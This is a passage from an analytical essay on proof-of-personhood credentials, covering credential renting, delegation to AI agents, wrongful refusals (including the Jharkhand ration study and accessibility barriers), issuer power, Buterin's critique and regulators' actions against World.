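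An issuer can also let holders cancel a credential and get a new one. This deters long-term buyers, who can't be sure the credential they bought will keep working, and it lets a person who gave up a credential under pressure replace it. But a seller could also use replacements to sell the same identity repeatedly to buyers who need it only for a day. The issuer could curb this by limiting replacements, though a limit would hurt people who keep losing their phones.

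A site can ask for a face check each time, which requires the enrolled person to be present, but a renter can pay that person to look into the camera. At the Russian median wage, 15 seconds of someone's time costs less than a cent. The checks make renting harder mainly because thousands of people have to be available when the renter needs them. They also require honest users to show their faces to a camera repeatedly. Ohlhaver and colleagues also note that World itself acknowledges that nobody can fully trust a check that runs on the user's phone, because the phone may run altered software or feed the check false images.

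Tying the credential to a physical device doesn't solve the problem either, because the holder can still lend the device to a relative or friend, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out. The survey mentions a proposed device that displays its owner's photograph. This would help a doorkeeper who can compare the picture with the visitor, but it would be of little use to a website.

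Lower limits per site directly raise the attacker's costs, as the table shows. Porcelli's design treats people who sell their own proofs as adversaries and relies on such a limit, so a seller can pass on no more than one person's quota. The limits also burden people with a good reason for two accounts, such as a teacher who separates her professional account from the one she uses to discuss her divorce.

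Another approach makes selling a credential dangerous for the seller. In *Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding*, Durak, Marco and Talayhan (2024) tie each token to a secret its owner wants to protect. According to C4DT's summary, *non/transferable anonymous tokens*, a client can't sell a voucher without giving the buyer a valuable secret. Ben would not sell his token for $12 if the secret controlled his savings.

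Kretzler and Li (2025), in *No Honor Among Crooks*, found a gap in this approach. Ben could keep the secret to himself and help the buyer's program when it spends the token. Their protocol ensures that a buyer who can spend the token either already knows the secret or can steal it while Ben is helping, without his noticing. This makes helping as risky as handing over the secret, and they prove the protocol secure.

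The deterrent is only as strong as the secret is valuable, so it does little to stop someone with empty accounts. An operator who depends on thousands of repeat sellers also has a good reason not to rob them. Idena's stake relied on a similar threat, which failed when operators set up the accounts themselves, because they held the keys from the start and the people taking the tests had nothing to withdraw. The protocol also can't stop Ben from opening the session himself and pasting in the developer's text, because he transfers no token.

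Finally, the law can punish people for lending credentials. In South Korea, sharing the private key of a national digital certificate is a crime, according to *zk-X509*. But a prosecutor has to find out who shared the key, and unlinkable credentials are designed to prevent that kind of tracing, so such a law works best against organisers who recruit in public.

### Delegation that a site permits

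Many sites will want to admit Alice's assistant while excluding the developer's program. Several products and protocols deal with programs or the people behind them, but they support different claims.

| Arrangement | Humanness and uniqueness | Presence | Authorisation | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | No | No | No | No |
| Authenticated delegation | Only if the person's login rests on a personhood credential | No | Yes, within the limits she set | No |
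| Program using Porcelli's tokens | Humanness, and uniqueness up to the quota | No | Only in general | No |
| World's agent verification | Yes, if tied to an Orb credential | No | Only if tied to the particular action | No |
| World ID for Zoom | Yes | Yes, at the time of the check | No | No |
| World's checks for bank customers | Humanness; uniqueness only with an Orb credential | Yes, with a liveness check | Only if tied to the particular payment | No |

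Web Bot Auth lets a program sign its requests to a website, so a search engine's crawler, for example, can show that it is not an impostor. The signature identifies the program but gives no information about any human. Sites can use it to admit well-behaved bots, but it doesn't expose bots posing as people, because their operators can leave the requests unsigned.

Authenticated delegation, which Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends the standards behind "log in with" buttons. Porcelli describes it as a way for a person to delegate to an agent and limit what it can do, while keeping accountability. Alice could let her assistant comment on bus routes but not on planning applications, and the council could check that she had authorised the comment. Of the arrangements here, this one supports authorisation best, but the service learns who the agent or its owner is. Porcelli's tokens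 show only that there is some person behind the program.

World is selling identity checks for both banks and AI agents. EconoTimes reported on 17 October 2026 that World had outlined possible checks for AI agents acting on a person's behalf. Two days later, Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, described a launch for banks that combines liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification. World's co-founder Alex Blania announced it at Money20/20, a finance industry conference, according to The420.in's *Sam Altman's World Launches AI Identity Tool to Fight Deepfake Banking Fraud* (2026). Besides proof that a human is behind an agent, a bank needs the customer to approve the specific payment after seeing the amount and recipient. Even if she is human, unique and fully verified, her agent may have misread an invoice and be about to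 pay the wrong company.

World ID for Zoom became generally available to business customers on 18 October. It is meant to show that the person on a video call is real and not a deepfake, a convincing AI-generated imitation. It doesn't by itself establish that the person is the finance director, and a human fraudster with his own World ID would pass. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, points out that some of the first firms to try it have a stake in its success. Pantera Capital led a $52.5 million purchase of World's cryptocurrency in July, and the cryptocurrency arm of Bain Capital took part in that sale and an earlier one. Their use of the product is therefore weak evidence that companies in general want it.

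Better tools for delegation could also make renting easier. At present, Ben takes a risk if he gives the developer his key, because the developer can use it for anything. With a permission limited to one comment on one consultation, he could earn his $12 safely. Kretzler and Li's protocol instead makes sharing dangerous, but it would be just as dangerous for Alice if her assistant ran on a company's servers and spent her tokens there. A site can't make delegation safe and renting dangerous if it can't tell them apart.

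The site can set different rules for different actions. For reading pages or checking bus times, a quota per person is enough, and it hardly matters who sent the program. For a vote or a large payment, the site can refuse programs and ask the holder to confirm the exact choice with a face or fingerprint check. Ben could still take the developer's money and confirm the choice himself. But if the vote is secret and the site gives him no receipt that proves how he voted, the developer can't check his vote unless somebody watches him cast it.

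## Who is wrongly refused, and what does it cost them?

A face check before every vote would make renting a credential harder, but it would also turn away some honest voters, as every check does to some extent. Porcelli quotes a human share of 47% of web traffic for 2025. At that share, a site that receives 1,000,000 requests gets 470,000 from humans. A filter that stops 95% of bot requests and wrongly blocks 2% of human requests would turn away 9,400 requests from humans and still admit 26,500 from bots.

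Moving the filter's threshold trades one number against the other. Suppose the scores again follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, this time averaging 70 for humans and 33 for bots. A threshold of 49.5 then gives the two numbers above, and other thresholds give these:

| Threshold | Human requests refused | Bot requests admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 600 (0.1%) | 128,000 (24%) |
| 45 | 2,900 (0.6%) | 61,000 (12%) |
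| 49.5 | 9,400 (2%) | 26,500 (5%) |
| 55 | 31,400 (6.7%) | 7,400 (1.4%) |
| 60 | 74,600 (16%) | 1,800 (0.3%) |

Moving the threshold from 45 to 49.5 stops about five more bots for each extra human refused, but moving it from 55 to 60 refuses about eight more humans for each extra bot stopped. The owner may not notice the wrongly refused humans, because bots still make up most of the blocked traffic. At a threshold of 49.5, an engineer who inspects a hundred blocked requests will find about two humans.

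### The same 2%

The harm done by a 2% refusal rate depends on whether the same people are refused each time. If every attempt has a 2% chance of failing, whoever makes it, refusal is a nuisance, because nearly everyone who fails gets in on the next try and only eight people in a million fail three times in a row. But if the same 2% of people fail every time, 20,000 in every million can never get in. They will probably be refused elsewhere too, since many sites buy the same few filters.

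A site owner can use second attempts to tell whether errors are random or always hit the same people. If errors are random, 2% of the people refused once will fail again, and if they always hit the same people, all of them will. But people who always fail eventually stop trying, so the measured refusal rate falls even though the site is no easier to enter. An owner who can't link visits by the same person also can't tell whether 9,400 refusals happened to 9,400 people or to 940 people ten times each.

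Random errors can be serious too if people can't try again soon. A household that must pass a check once a month to collect its food, and has a 2% chance of failing each time, has a 22% chance of losing at least one month's food in a year.

### Missing papers and phones

The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that just over 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official identity documents. This replaces the older estimate of 850 million that Adler and colleagues cited. More than half are children whose births nobody registered, so at most about 400 million are adults. In Sub-Saharan Africa about a fifth of adults have no ID, and in Niger men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one.

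A system that relies on digital state IDs would exclude far more people. Eichholtzer (2026), in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, counts over 2.8 billion people, 1.8 billion of them adults, without access to an ID they can use online, down from 3.3 billion in 2021. The current figure understates how many would be excluded, because many people whose country offers such an ID don't have one. In the countries with online IDs that the World Bank surveyed, about 32% of adults said they owned one and 23% had used it. Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap* gives somewhat higher figures, 40% and 30%, for developing countries with advanced systems.

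People who lack one kind of proof often lack the alternatives too. About 41% of adults without an ID told the World Bank's surveyors that they couldn't buy a SIM card, so a site that accepts a phone number instead of an ID will refuse many of the same people. Eichholtzer warns of a "smartphone trap", in which a digital wallet excludes the poorest because it needs an expensive phone. She suggests printed QR codes and wallets that run on a SIM card or a remote server. These would help, but a printed code can't calculate a new pseudonym for each site, so its holder would have less privacy than someone with a good phone.

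### Fingers and eyes that scanners can't read

Some people have no usable fingerprints. The World Bank's *Primer on Biometrics for ID Systems* explains that small children's prints haven't developed enough, that ageing skin becomes loose and dry, and that manual labourers often have trouble with scanners. Iris scanners may fail on people with cataracts, glaucoma or albinism, and sometimes on people who wear glasses or contact lenses.

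These capture failures happen before the system compares an applicant with other people's records, so they add to the number of newcomers refused because of false matches during deduplication. A company can truthfully advertise a very low matching error rate while its scanner fails to capture one applicant in a thousand, which would be about eight million people across the world's population.

An issuer can wrongly refuse fewer people by accepting a second biometric. European and American public purchasing rules already treat reliance on a single biometric as insufficient, according to *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (Sajka, White and Cooper, 2021), a draft note for the web's standards body, the W3C. They recommend offering a choice of unrelated biometrics, because someone with worn fingertips may have readable eyes. The issuer then has to record both from everyone who can give both, or someone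 could enrol twice, once with a finger and once with an eye.

### Tests that disabled people fail

A blind person can't read distorted letters, and a text description that a screen reader could read aloud would give away the answer. The W3C's accessibility guidelines therefore let a site leave the picture undescribed if it offers another test that uses a different sense. The usual alternative is a recording of distorted speech, which deaf people can't use, so someone who is both deaf and blind can use neither test. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 115 of 1,780 respondents, or 6.5%, were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing. The sample was not controlled, so the share among all screen reader users may differ.

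Even people who can hear the recording often fail. A11y Paradise's *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use* summarises an older experiment in which blind participants solved 42.9% of audio puzzles on the first try. With better playback controls and the same recordings, they solved 68.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the controls. For example, a screen reader may talk over the recording whenever the user moves to the answer box. A site can fix the controls without making the puzzle easier for a bot.

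Sajka and colleagues write that puzzles can also exclude people with dyslexia, dyscalculia (difficulty with numbers) or anxiety, which repeated failure makes worse, and people who don't know English. In a WebAIM survey (2024), screen reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most troublesome thing on the web by a notable margin, and the ranking had hardly changed in 14 years. The survey measured frustration, not how many people gave up.

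Background scoring may work against disabled people, although it spares them a puzzle and Sajka and colleagues welcome it where it works reliably. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) compared eight sighted people with eight blind or low-vision people on 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted group completed 99% of the tasks, while the blind and low-vision group completed 85% and took 2.28 times as long. The blind and low-vision participants went through each page in sequence, paused for the screen reader to finish and repeated actions to make sure they had worked. The study was small and included no bot checks, but a filter that treats wandering mouse movements and a steady pace as signs of a human could easily misclassify this way of working as a script. The risk may grow, since 41% of respondents to WebAIM's 2026 survey use AI for guidance with online tasks, and a filter designed to detect AI agents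 might flag some of them.

Designers often suggest sending a code to the visitor's phone instead. *Broken Access* (2026) found problems with this too, such as a verification call that arrives while the screen reader is reading instructions, or a code that expires before the user has finished listening. New designs should be tested with enough disabled people to find such faults. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which uses a thermal image instead of a puzzle, recruited 20 visually impaired volunteers among its 50 participants, an unusually high share. But even if all 20 had passed, the true failure rate for visually impaired users could have been as high as 14%.

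### People who refuse

Some people could pass the check but choose not to take it. They may not trust a company with a scan of their eyes, or their religion may forbid them to uncover their face before a stranger. An issuer can't count them from its own records because they never apply. Surveys of the general public could estimate their number, but the questions would have to be about a particular scheme, since someone who refuses a private company's scanner may accept a passport office's camera.

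Whether someone who objects to an iris scan has been wrongly refused depends on what the credential is for. If a game requires the scan, she can play another game, and it's reasonable to call that her choice. But she has to give up either her objection or her income when a welfare office requires it, and the office can't fairly call the result voluntary, even though no machine rejected her.

An issuer can accommodate some objections cheaply. Eichholtzer recommends female enrolment staff to reach more women, which may be enough for a woman who would uncover her face only in front of another woman. Female staff would not help someone who objects to the scan itself.

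Protecting their privacy can also make verification harder for people who never reach an issuer. Sajka and colleagues found that private browsing and blocked cookies can make reCAPTCHA fall back on its old puzzles for people who use assistive technology. A blind person who hides her browsing history may therefore get a picture puzzle she can't see.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how biometric checks harm the people who must pass them comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. India's ration system provides cheap grain to about 800 million people through local dealers, some of whom steal part of it. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines what happened when the state required people to prove their identity through Aadhaar to collect their grain.

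The core of the study was a randomised trial in 132 blocks, which are subdivisions of a district. In 87 blocks the requirement was introduced first, while the others kept the old system until May 2017. Because chance decided which blocks went first, the researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the requirement. They used household surveys to measure how much grain people received, and compared this with how much the government had sent to the dealers. The gap between the two amounts is called leakage.

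The requirement did not reduce leakage, but it did cause more people to miss out on their grain and made collecting it more burdensome for the rest. The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues had reached the same verdict, "pain without gain", from a survey of 890 households in June 2017. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, they explain why the check saved so little. Leakage was about 20% in the comparison blocks, but at most 3% of ration cards there were fake. Much of the theft was by dealers who gave real customers less than they were owed, and a dealer can scan a customer's finger and still hand over five kilos too little.

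In July 2017 the state began using the digital records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and deducted that amount from the dealer's next delivery, a policy called reconciliation. Many dealers had already sold the grain, so they had less to hand out. In the blocks that had used the check longest, an additional 1.6 million people, 13% of all beneficiaries, received nothing in the first month. Over four months, 49% of the reduction in deliveries came out of what households received, and the other 51% or so was stolen grain that the state recovered. After complaints from dealers and customers, the state suspended the policy within four months.

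The two teams draw different conclusions. Muralidharan and colleagues report that corruption fell over the course of the reforms, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze and colleagues reply that the savings were a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had taken earlier, and that they had mostly faded within three months. Muralidharan and colleagues also argue that reconciliation could have worked without hurting households if the state had ignored the dealers' old stocks. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from blocks with smaller stocks, because the state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once and left no comparison group. The finding that the check alone did harm without reducing theft is much firmer, since it comes from the randomised part of the study and both teams accept it.

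The state had also cancelled ration cards that were not linked to an Aadhaar number. It called the cards fake and gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The researchers' survey showed that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste. Nobody had told these families about the cancellations. One was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

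Jharkhand resumed reconciliation in August 2018, after the period the study covered, so the study can't show whether it worked better the second time. Jharkhand's scheme differs from most personhood credentials because people had to pass the check whenever they collected food. An issuer that scans people only once, when they enrol, gives them fewer chances to fail, but anyone who fails at enrolment has no credential until the issuer corrects the mistake.

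### Weighing the two errors

Whether a filter is worth having depends on its error rates, on what each error costs and on how many bots there are. Let *b* be the share of requests that come from bots, *s* the share of bots the filter stops and *r* the share of humans it refuses. If refusing a human costs C_R and admitting a bot costs C_A, the filter does more good than harm when

*b* × *s* × C_A > (1 − *b*) × *r* × C_R.

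If refusing a human does as much harm as admitting a bot, a filter that stops 95% of bots and refuses 2% of humans is worth running once bots make more than about 2% of requests. If refusing a human does twenty times as much harm, the same filter is worth running only when bots make more than about 30% of requests.

The rule for a single request follows the same logic. The site should refuse it if the probability that it comes from a bot exceeds

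C_R / (C_R + C_A).

The break-even probability that an applicant is a bot, above which refusing does less expected harm than admitting, is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful. It rises to 95% when refusing a human is twenty times as harmful as admitting a bot, and falls to 9% when admitting a bot is ten times as harmful as refusing a human. Of the five thresholds in the opening table, 49.5 results in the least harm in the first case, 45 in the second and 60 in the third.

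A game might reasonably use the equal-cost setting, because a refused player loses an evening's entertainment and a bot spoils somebody else's. In Jharkhand at most 3% of cards were fake, so if our filter had checked 1,000 cards, it would have stopped about 28 fake ones and refused about 19 real households. A fake card and a refused household involve the same amount of grain, but a hungry family needs it far more than the treasury does. If the family's loss is even one and a half times as serious as the treasury's, the filter does more harm than good.

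In a vote, it also matters whom the system refuses. If a million voters are split evenly between two options, refusing 20,000 of them at random leaves the result close to a tie. But if the 20,000 have something in common, such as age or poverty, and would have voted 80 to 20 for one option, the other option wins by 12,000 votes. Adding 12,000 fake ballots for that option would have the same effect, so an electoral authority has as much reason to worry about concentrated refusals as about fake votes.

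The rule has two weaknesses in practice. First, the people who set the threshold usually bear the losses from only one of the errors. A shop loses money to the fraud it admits, while most of the harm from a refusal falls on the customer. Second, refused customers may never complain. About two-thirds of the screen reader users WebAIM surveyed in 2024 rarely or never contacted a site's owner about a barrier. Sites therefore have a reason to set their thresholds too high, even if they apply the rule honestly to their own losses.

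The rule's other weakness is that it adds up losses across people, so it could justify shutting out the same thousand people forever if this saved everyone else a little money. Repeated refusals should count for more, since someone refused by every bank is far worse off than a hundred people each refused once. But for food, money or votes, it seems better to require that every eligible person have a way in, regardless of the average loss.

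### Other ways in

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people can choose between government documents, social connections and biometrics. If two issuers each wrongly refuse 2% of people and their errors are unrelated, only one person in 2,500 is refused by both. The errors are probably related, though. For example, a labourer with worn fingertips may also be too poor to own a smartphone. If half of the people one issuer refuses are also refused by the other, 1% still have no credential. Some people will enrol with both issuers, so a site has to decide how many double votes it will accept to include people whom a single issuer would miss.

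A refused person can also appeal to a human. At £1 per review, appeals from the 9,400 humans refused in the opening example would cost £9,400. But if the bots also appealed their 503,500 blocked requests, the total would rise to over £500,000. Appeals are much more practical at enrolment, where a person needs to win only once and can appear in front of the reviewer. The World Bank's primer describes two versions: an operator can check by hand when a machine fails to match someone, and a qualified "introducer" can vouch for an applicant who has no documents. An introducer could take bribes, so the issuer should limit how many people each one may introduce and recheck some of those people.

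The third remedy is to let people in without any credential but allow them to do less. Sajka and colleagues give the example of a ticket site that permits three searches a day, which is enough for a concertgoer but useless to a tout. When people can't manage with less, as with food, the alternative has to deliver the full benefit, and whoever runs it must not lose by using it. Drèze and colleagues describe a widow whose fingerprints the scanner can't read. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, because it cost him nothing. Under reconciliation, he would have had to supply it from his own stock, so he was likely to stop.

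Security engineers object that attackers will use any exception too. Researchers at the University of Maryland solved Google's audio puzzles 90% of the time with Google's own speech recognition, and hCaptcha, which sells bot checks, writes that abuse by bot operators "inevitably occurs" when accessible options are available. Suppose the main check admits 5% of bots and the accessible one admits 40%. If 530,000 bots all switched to the accessible check, the site would admit 212,000 of them instead of 26,500. Google has sometimes withheld the audio version, telling users that their computer "may be sending automated queries", which locked out blind users who depended on it.

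The objection that accessible alternatives help attackers is weak for CAPTCHAs. Commercial services solve the picture puzzles for half a cent or less each, so withdrawing the audio version hardly slows an attacker. The objection is stronger for exceptions in a system that is otherwise hard to cheat, such as one that scans irises. If an issuer excused anyone who claimed to have an eye disease, people would claim to have one so they could enrol twice.

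But the exception doesn't have to be easier for an attacker. Audio puzzles failed because speech recognition improved until software could solve them at least as well as blind people could. An appointment with a trained examiner works for a blind person but is very impractical for somebody who wants ten thousand accounts. It is also slower and more expensive, and the issuer should bear that cost because its scanner caused the problem.

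Some designers would instead keep a register of disabled people and exempt them from the test. Sajka and colleagues report that disabled people and their organisations usually oppose such registers strongly, because they stigmatise people and reveal private information. A site can avoid these problems by offering the alternative to everyone without asking why they want it. hCaptcha has proposed combining its accessibility registration with Privacy Pass tokens, which would limit how often each person could use the exemption while preventing sites from tracing them.

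A consultation can also accept every response and count those without a credential separately. The health department could have published both totals for its vaping survey and read the comments in both groups. A set of 90,835 identical answers would have stood out in the total for responses without a credential, and a pensioner without a smartphone could still have responded.

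## Who controls the credentials, and could they be used against their holders?

If people need a credential to take part in a consultation, the issuer decides who can participate. Cryptography can hide from the issuer what Alice does with her credential, but the issuer still decides whether she has one. A consultation that also accepts responses without a credential protects people from both a hostile issuer and a faulty scanner.

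### What an issuer can do

An issuer can misuse its position in at least four ways without breaking any cryptography. The people affected would notice some of these abuses much sooner than others.

| What the issuer does | What the holder notices | What a site notices | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to enrol someone | The refusal, but perhaps not the real reason | Nothing | Refusal rates for different groups, if the issuer publishes them |
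| Cancels a credential | Her proofs stop working | An invalid proof, like any other | Complaints from holders |
| Creates false people | Nothing | Valid proofs, or at most a suspicious surge | Enrolment records, compared with staff and equipment |
| Chooses which sites may ask | Some sites don't offer the option | Its own rejection | The list of approved sites |

Fake identities are the hardest abuse to detect because they have no victim to complain. *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (Buterin, 2023) points out that outsiders can't verify that one of World's Orbs has no back door, so the organisation behind it could create any number of fake identities even if the software were perfect. Adding 90,835 fake people to World's 18 million would raise enrolment by only 0.5%, which would be easy to miss in a growing system. If each had sent one response to the vaping consultation,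 they would have outnumbered the 27,921 unflagged responses by more than three to one.

Buterin discusses two defences. One is regular audits of Orbs, which he compares to international nuclear inspections. The other is for each credential to carry a provable record of the Orb or manufacturer it came from, so that sites could stop accepting credentials from a corrupt source. But if a corrupt Orb had enrolled 5,000 real people along with 50,000 invented ones, the real people would lose their credentials too. Showing a site the record of origin would also reveal roughly where the holder enrolled.

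An issuer can control which sites may ask for its credentials without seeing who visits those sites. Adler and colleagues note that private companies in India must apply to the government before they can identify people through Aadhaar, and that card networks have excluded some online pornography. An issuer could similarly bar a trade union's forum from asking for credentials.

Personhood credentials also give sites more power, because a banned person can't open a new account. This is useful against a persistent fraudster, but it is just as effective against someone who accidentally broke an obscure rule or deliberately broke a controversial one.

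### Several issuers, one credential from each

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. This keeps the total per person low enough to hinder mass deception, and somebody whom one issuer refuses can try another. They prefer this to a single issuer that gives everybody exactly one credential, because anyone who distrusted that issuer would have to give in or stay out. Letting people get as many credentials as they liked would leave no issuer with much power over them, but a site couldn't then limit anyone to one account. Adler and colleagues concede that a site accepting three issuers might have to let one person open three accounts, but consider this much less harmful than a hundred.

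The concession lets attackers recruit fewer people. With three issuers, a campaign could open 90,835 accounts with about a third as many people, or somewhat more, since few recruits would hold all three credentials.

Adding issuers also makes it harder to exclude people but easier to create fake ones. Every issuer would have to refuse Alice to shut her out completely, but a single corrupt issuer can flood a site with fake people. If each of three issuers has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are corrupt and a 27% chance that at least one is.

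The issuers may not be independent, however. If three companies all enrol people by reading the same national identity card, a government that withdraws Alice's card can cut her off from all three. The remedies Adler and colleagues suggest for duplicate credentials have a similar drawback. Issuers that rely on the same card could check privately whether another issuer has already used it, but then everyone depends on whoever issues the card. A site could instead accept issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that enrol only their own residents. That prevents most duplicates but leaves each resident with only one issuer.

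The compromise therefore suits a discussion forum better than a close vote. In a forum, a few extra accounts do little damage, and it matters more that nobody can silence a member everywhere.

### Buterin's objection to one identity per person

In 2023 Buterin thought that a site could preserve pseudonymity by letting each credential holder create up to five profiles. Two years later, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (Buterin, 2025), he argued that any fixed limit is risky, even if it allows more than one profile. He accepts that wrapping an ID in zero-knowledge (ZK) proofs hides a person's name and keeps sites from linking her accounts, but he objects to the limit itself, whether it comes from an iris scan or a passport.

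Limiting each person to one account per site affects pseudonymity first. An ordinary person can fairly easily get about five Google accounts today, and many people keep one social media account for the public and another for friends. Under that limit, Alice couldn't post pseudonymously about her epilepsy on a social network where her colleagues already know her account. The network could let her use several unlinkable names, but Buterin expects companies to choose whatever suits their own business and political interests.

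It also makes coercion more effective. A border official who forced Alice to hand over the secret used to generate her nullifiers could calculate those for the council's site and the epilepsy forum, then look for both. With ordinary accounts, she could show him two and keep quiet about a third, because he wouldn't know how many she had. If everyone knew that each person had exactly five identities, he would ask for all five. Buterin mentions that the US government had begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that employers could make similar demands.

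He proposes instead that *N* identities should cost *N*². He reasons that if votes can be bought, someone with ten times an ordinary user's resources can buy ten times as many. Each vote is also worth ten times as much to her, because she has ten times as much at stake in the result. Voting is therefore worth 100 times as much to her, so the cost of identities should rise with the square of their number. If the first identity cost $1, five would cost $25, which a person with a good reason for privacy might pay. The number needed for the vaping campaign would cost one buyer about $8.25 billion, compared with $90,835 at a flat dollar each.

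The weakness is that the seller has to know how many identities a buyer already has. A hidden one-per-person credential could let the seller count them, but then a coercer could demand the secret behind it. A campaign can also divide its purchases among many people. If renting a person costs $12, the cheapest plan is to rent about 22,700 people and have each buy four identities for $16. That comes to about $636,000, roughly half of what the same campaign would cost if each person could get only one. Squaring the price makes it very expensive for one person to pose as thousands, but is a much weaker deterrent when a campaign can hire many people.

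Buterin acknowledges that the ideal is hard to achieve and settles for "pluralistic identity", in which no issuer dominates. People might have a passport, a few online accounts and some friends who vouch for them, and each additional form of identity would be harder to get. Nobody could demand to see them all, because nobody would know how many a person had. He thinks the biggest risk is that one form of ID approaches 100% market share, because sites could then require it. He would like one-per-person projects such as World to supply the first millions of members for networks of people who vouch for one another, rather than become universal themselves.

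Adler's compromise partly withstands this objection. If a site accepts three issuers but most people have enrolled with only one or two, Alice can plausibly deny having a third credential. She loses that protection if nearly everyone has all three.

### Replies to Buterin

Cryptographers have worked on ways to prevent the loss of pseudonymity. *Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a user log in to the same community under new, unlinkable names whenever she likes, while the community can still restrain people who break its rules. This would let Alice discuss her epilepsy without her colleagues knowing. But the site would have to agree to install the system, and Buterin complains that sites won't.

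Buterin describes a scheme that can make coercion harder. Alice and the site jointly calculate her identifier, so she can't prove which account is hers unless the site helps. The border official would then need the site's cooperation as well as hers. But he could still make her unlock her phone and open each app, and the site must be online and willing to take part.

Pluralism has drawbacks too. IPTF, a privacy group in the Ethereum project, notes that weak evidence such as an email address is easy to get but also easy to forge at scale, while strong evidence such as a passport requires a cooperative government. A stateless person with only weak evidence would look much like a forger. McMullen sides with Buterin in *ZK Won't Save Us*, but runs an identity company that may well benefit from a market that no single rival dominates.

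Buterin also opposes obstructing every identity scheme to defend full anonymity. He fears that one person could then always pose as ten thousand, so money and centralised identity systems would take over anyway. His two essays therefore support proof of personhood as long as it stays incomplete. This is awkward for a company whose product becomes more useful to every site as more people enrol.

### What happens to people who decline

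A credential can be legally voluntary and still hard to refuse. Suppose a site has 1,000 human accounts and 1,000 bots, and no bot can get a credential. Before anyone verifies, an account has a 50% chance of being human. Once 80% of the humans have verified, the unverified accounts are 200 humans and 1,000 bots, so an unverified account has only a 17% chance of being human. Once 95% have verified, the chance is below 5%. Each person who verifies makes those who haven't look more suspicious, which gives them a stronger reason to verify.

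Adler and colleagues see a benefit in this mechanism when it applies to AI agents. They cite an economic result known as unravelling: if honest parties can prove their honesty, people can infer that those who offer no proof probably can't. The result assumes that all honest parties can readily provide proof, but people without documents can't, and some who could would rather not. Readers may still discount what these people write, and Adler and colleagues warn that readers may even label it disinformation. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look like the work of bots.

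Adler and colleagues counter that having no such credentials may be worse. If AI-driven deception overwhelms websites and no better tool exists, institutions may demand legal names and link them to everything people do online. A credential that reveals only that someone is a person would be much better.

Whether a personhood credential is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Suppose 20 of the 100 sites Alice uses ask for her passport and 80 ask for nothing. She gains privacy if the 20 switch to a personhood credential, but if the 80 also start asking for one, she must pass a check at sites that used to let her in freely. The 20 could also keep their passport checks. For example, Singal reports that World now sells its checks to banks, but banks generally have to know their customers' legal identity already, so the credential is an additional check.

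Laws could secure the benefit by requiring sites to accept a personhood credential wherever they don't need a name, and by forbidding them to ask for a credential where they don't need to check visitors at all. EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that digital ID systems in general leave holders exposed to the companies that collect their information, and considers legal protections as important as the IDs themselves.

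### World and its regulators

World has had to defend its enrolment practices on four continents.

| Place | Action | Main grounds | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The government suspended enrolment in August 2023, and the High Court ordered World to delete biometric data in May 2025 | No adequate impact assessment; payment undermined consent | The court allowed seven days for deletion |
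| Spain | The data protection agency suspended data collection in March 2024 | Poor information, minors' data, no way to withdraw consent | A preventive warning in February 2026, after which World's relaunch was put off |
| Portugal | The regulator halted collection for 90 days in March 2024 | Minors' data, poor information, no deletion | The order was temporary |
| Hong Kong | The privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024 | Excessive collection; retention for up to ten years | Scanning had to end |
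| South Korea | The regulator imposed fines of about 1.1 billion won in September 2024 | No valid consent for sensitive data; improper transfers abroad | World also had to correct the faults |
| Germany | The Bavarian regulator ordered deletion and explicit consent in December 2024 | Insecure storage, no sufficient legal basis, no proper right to erasure | World appealed |
| Brazil | The regulator banned payment for scans in January 2025 | Payment could interfere with free consent | The regulator rejected an appeal |

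The German case has the widest reach because World has its European headquarters in Bavaria, where the regulator, BayLDA, takes the lead for the whole EU. BayLDA announced its order on 19 December 2024 in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). The full decision (BayLDA, 2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It ordered the Foundation to delete European users' codes, obtain explicit consent before comparing new ones, and give people a way to have their codes erased.

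The Foundation disputed nearly all of this. It argued that iris codes aren't personal data because it doesn't link them to names, and that nobody could reproduce one without an Orb and its private algorithm. It also denied that the codes were legally biometric data, since they are meant to confirm that someone is a person, not to identify which one. The first argument has some force if the concern is theft by an outsider. The second is weaker, because the system is designed to recognise the same person if she comes back.

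Tools for Humanity's privacy chief, Damien Kieran, told Euronews (2024) that the criticism concerned a database of iris codes that World no longer kept. His response addresses only part of the order, which also covers the secret shares into which World had been splitting the codes since May 2024. According to the BayLDA decision, one of the initial holders of these shares was the Foundation's own European subsidiary, and the agreements with that subsidiary and with Tools for Humanity included a contractual penalty for merging the shares. Outside institutions took over later, but at first the separation relied heavily on contracts between related companies.

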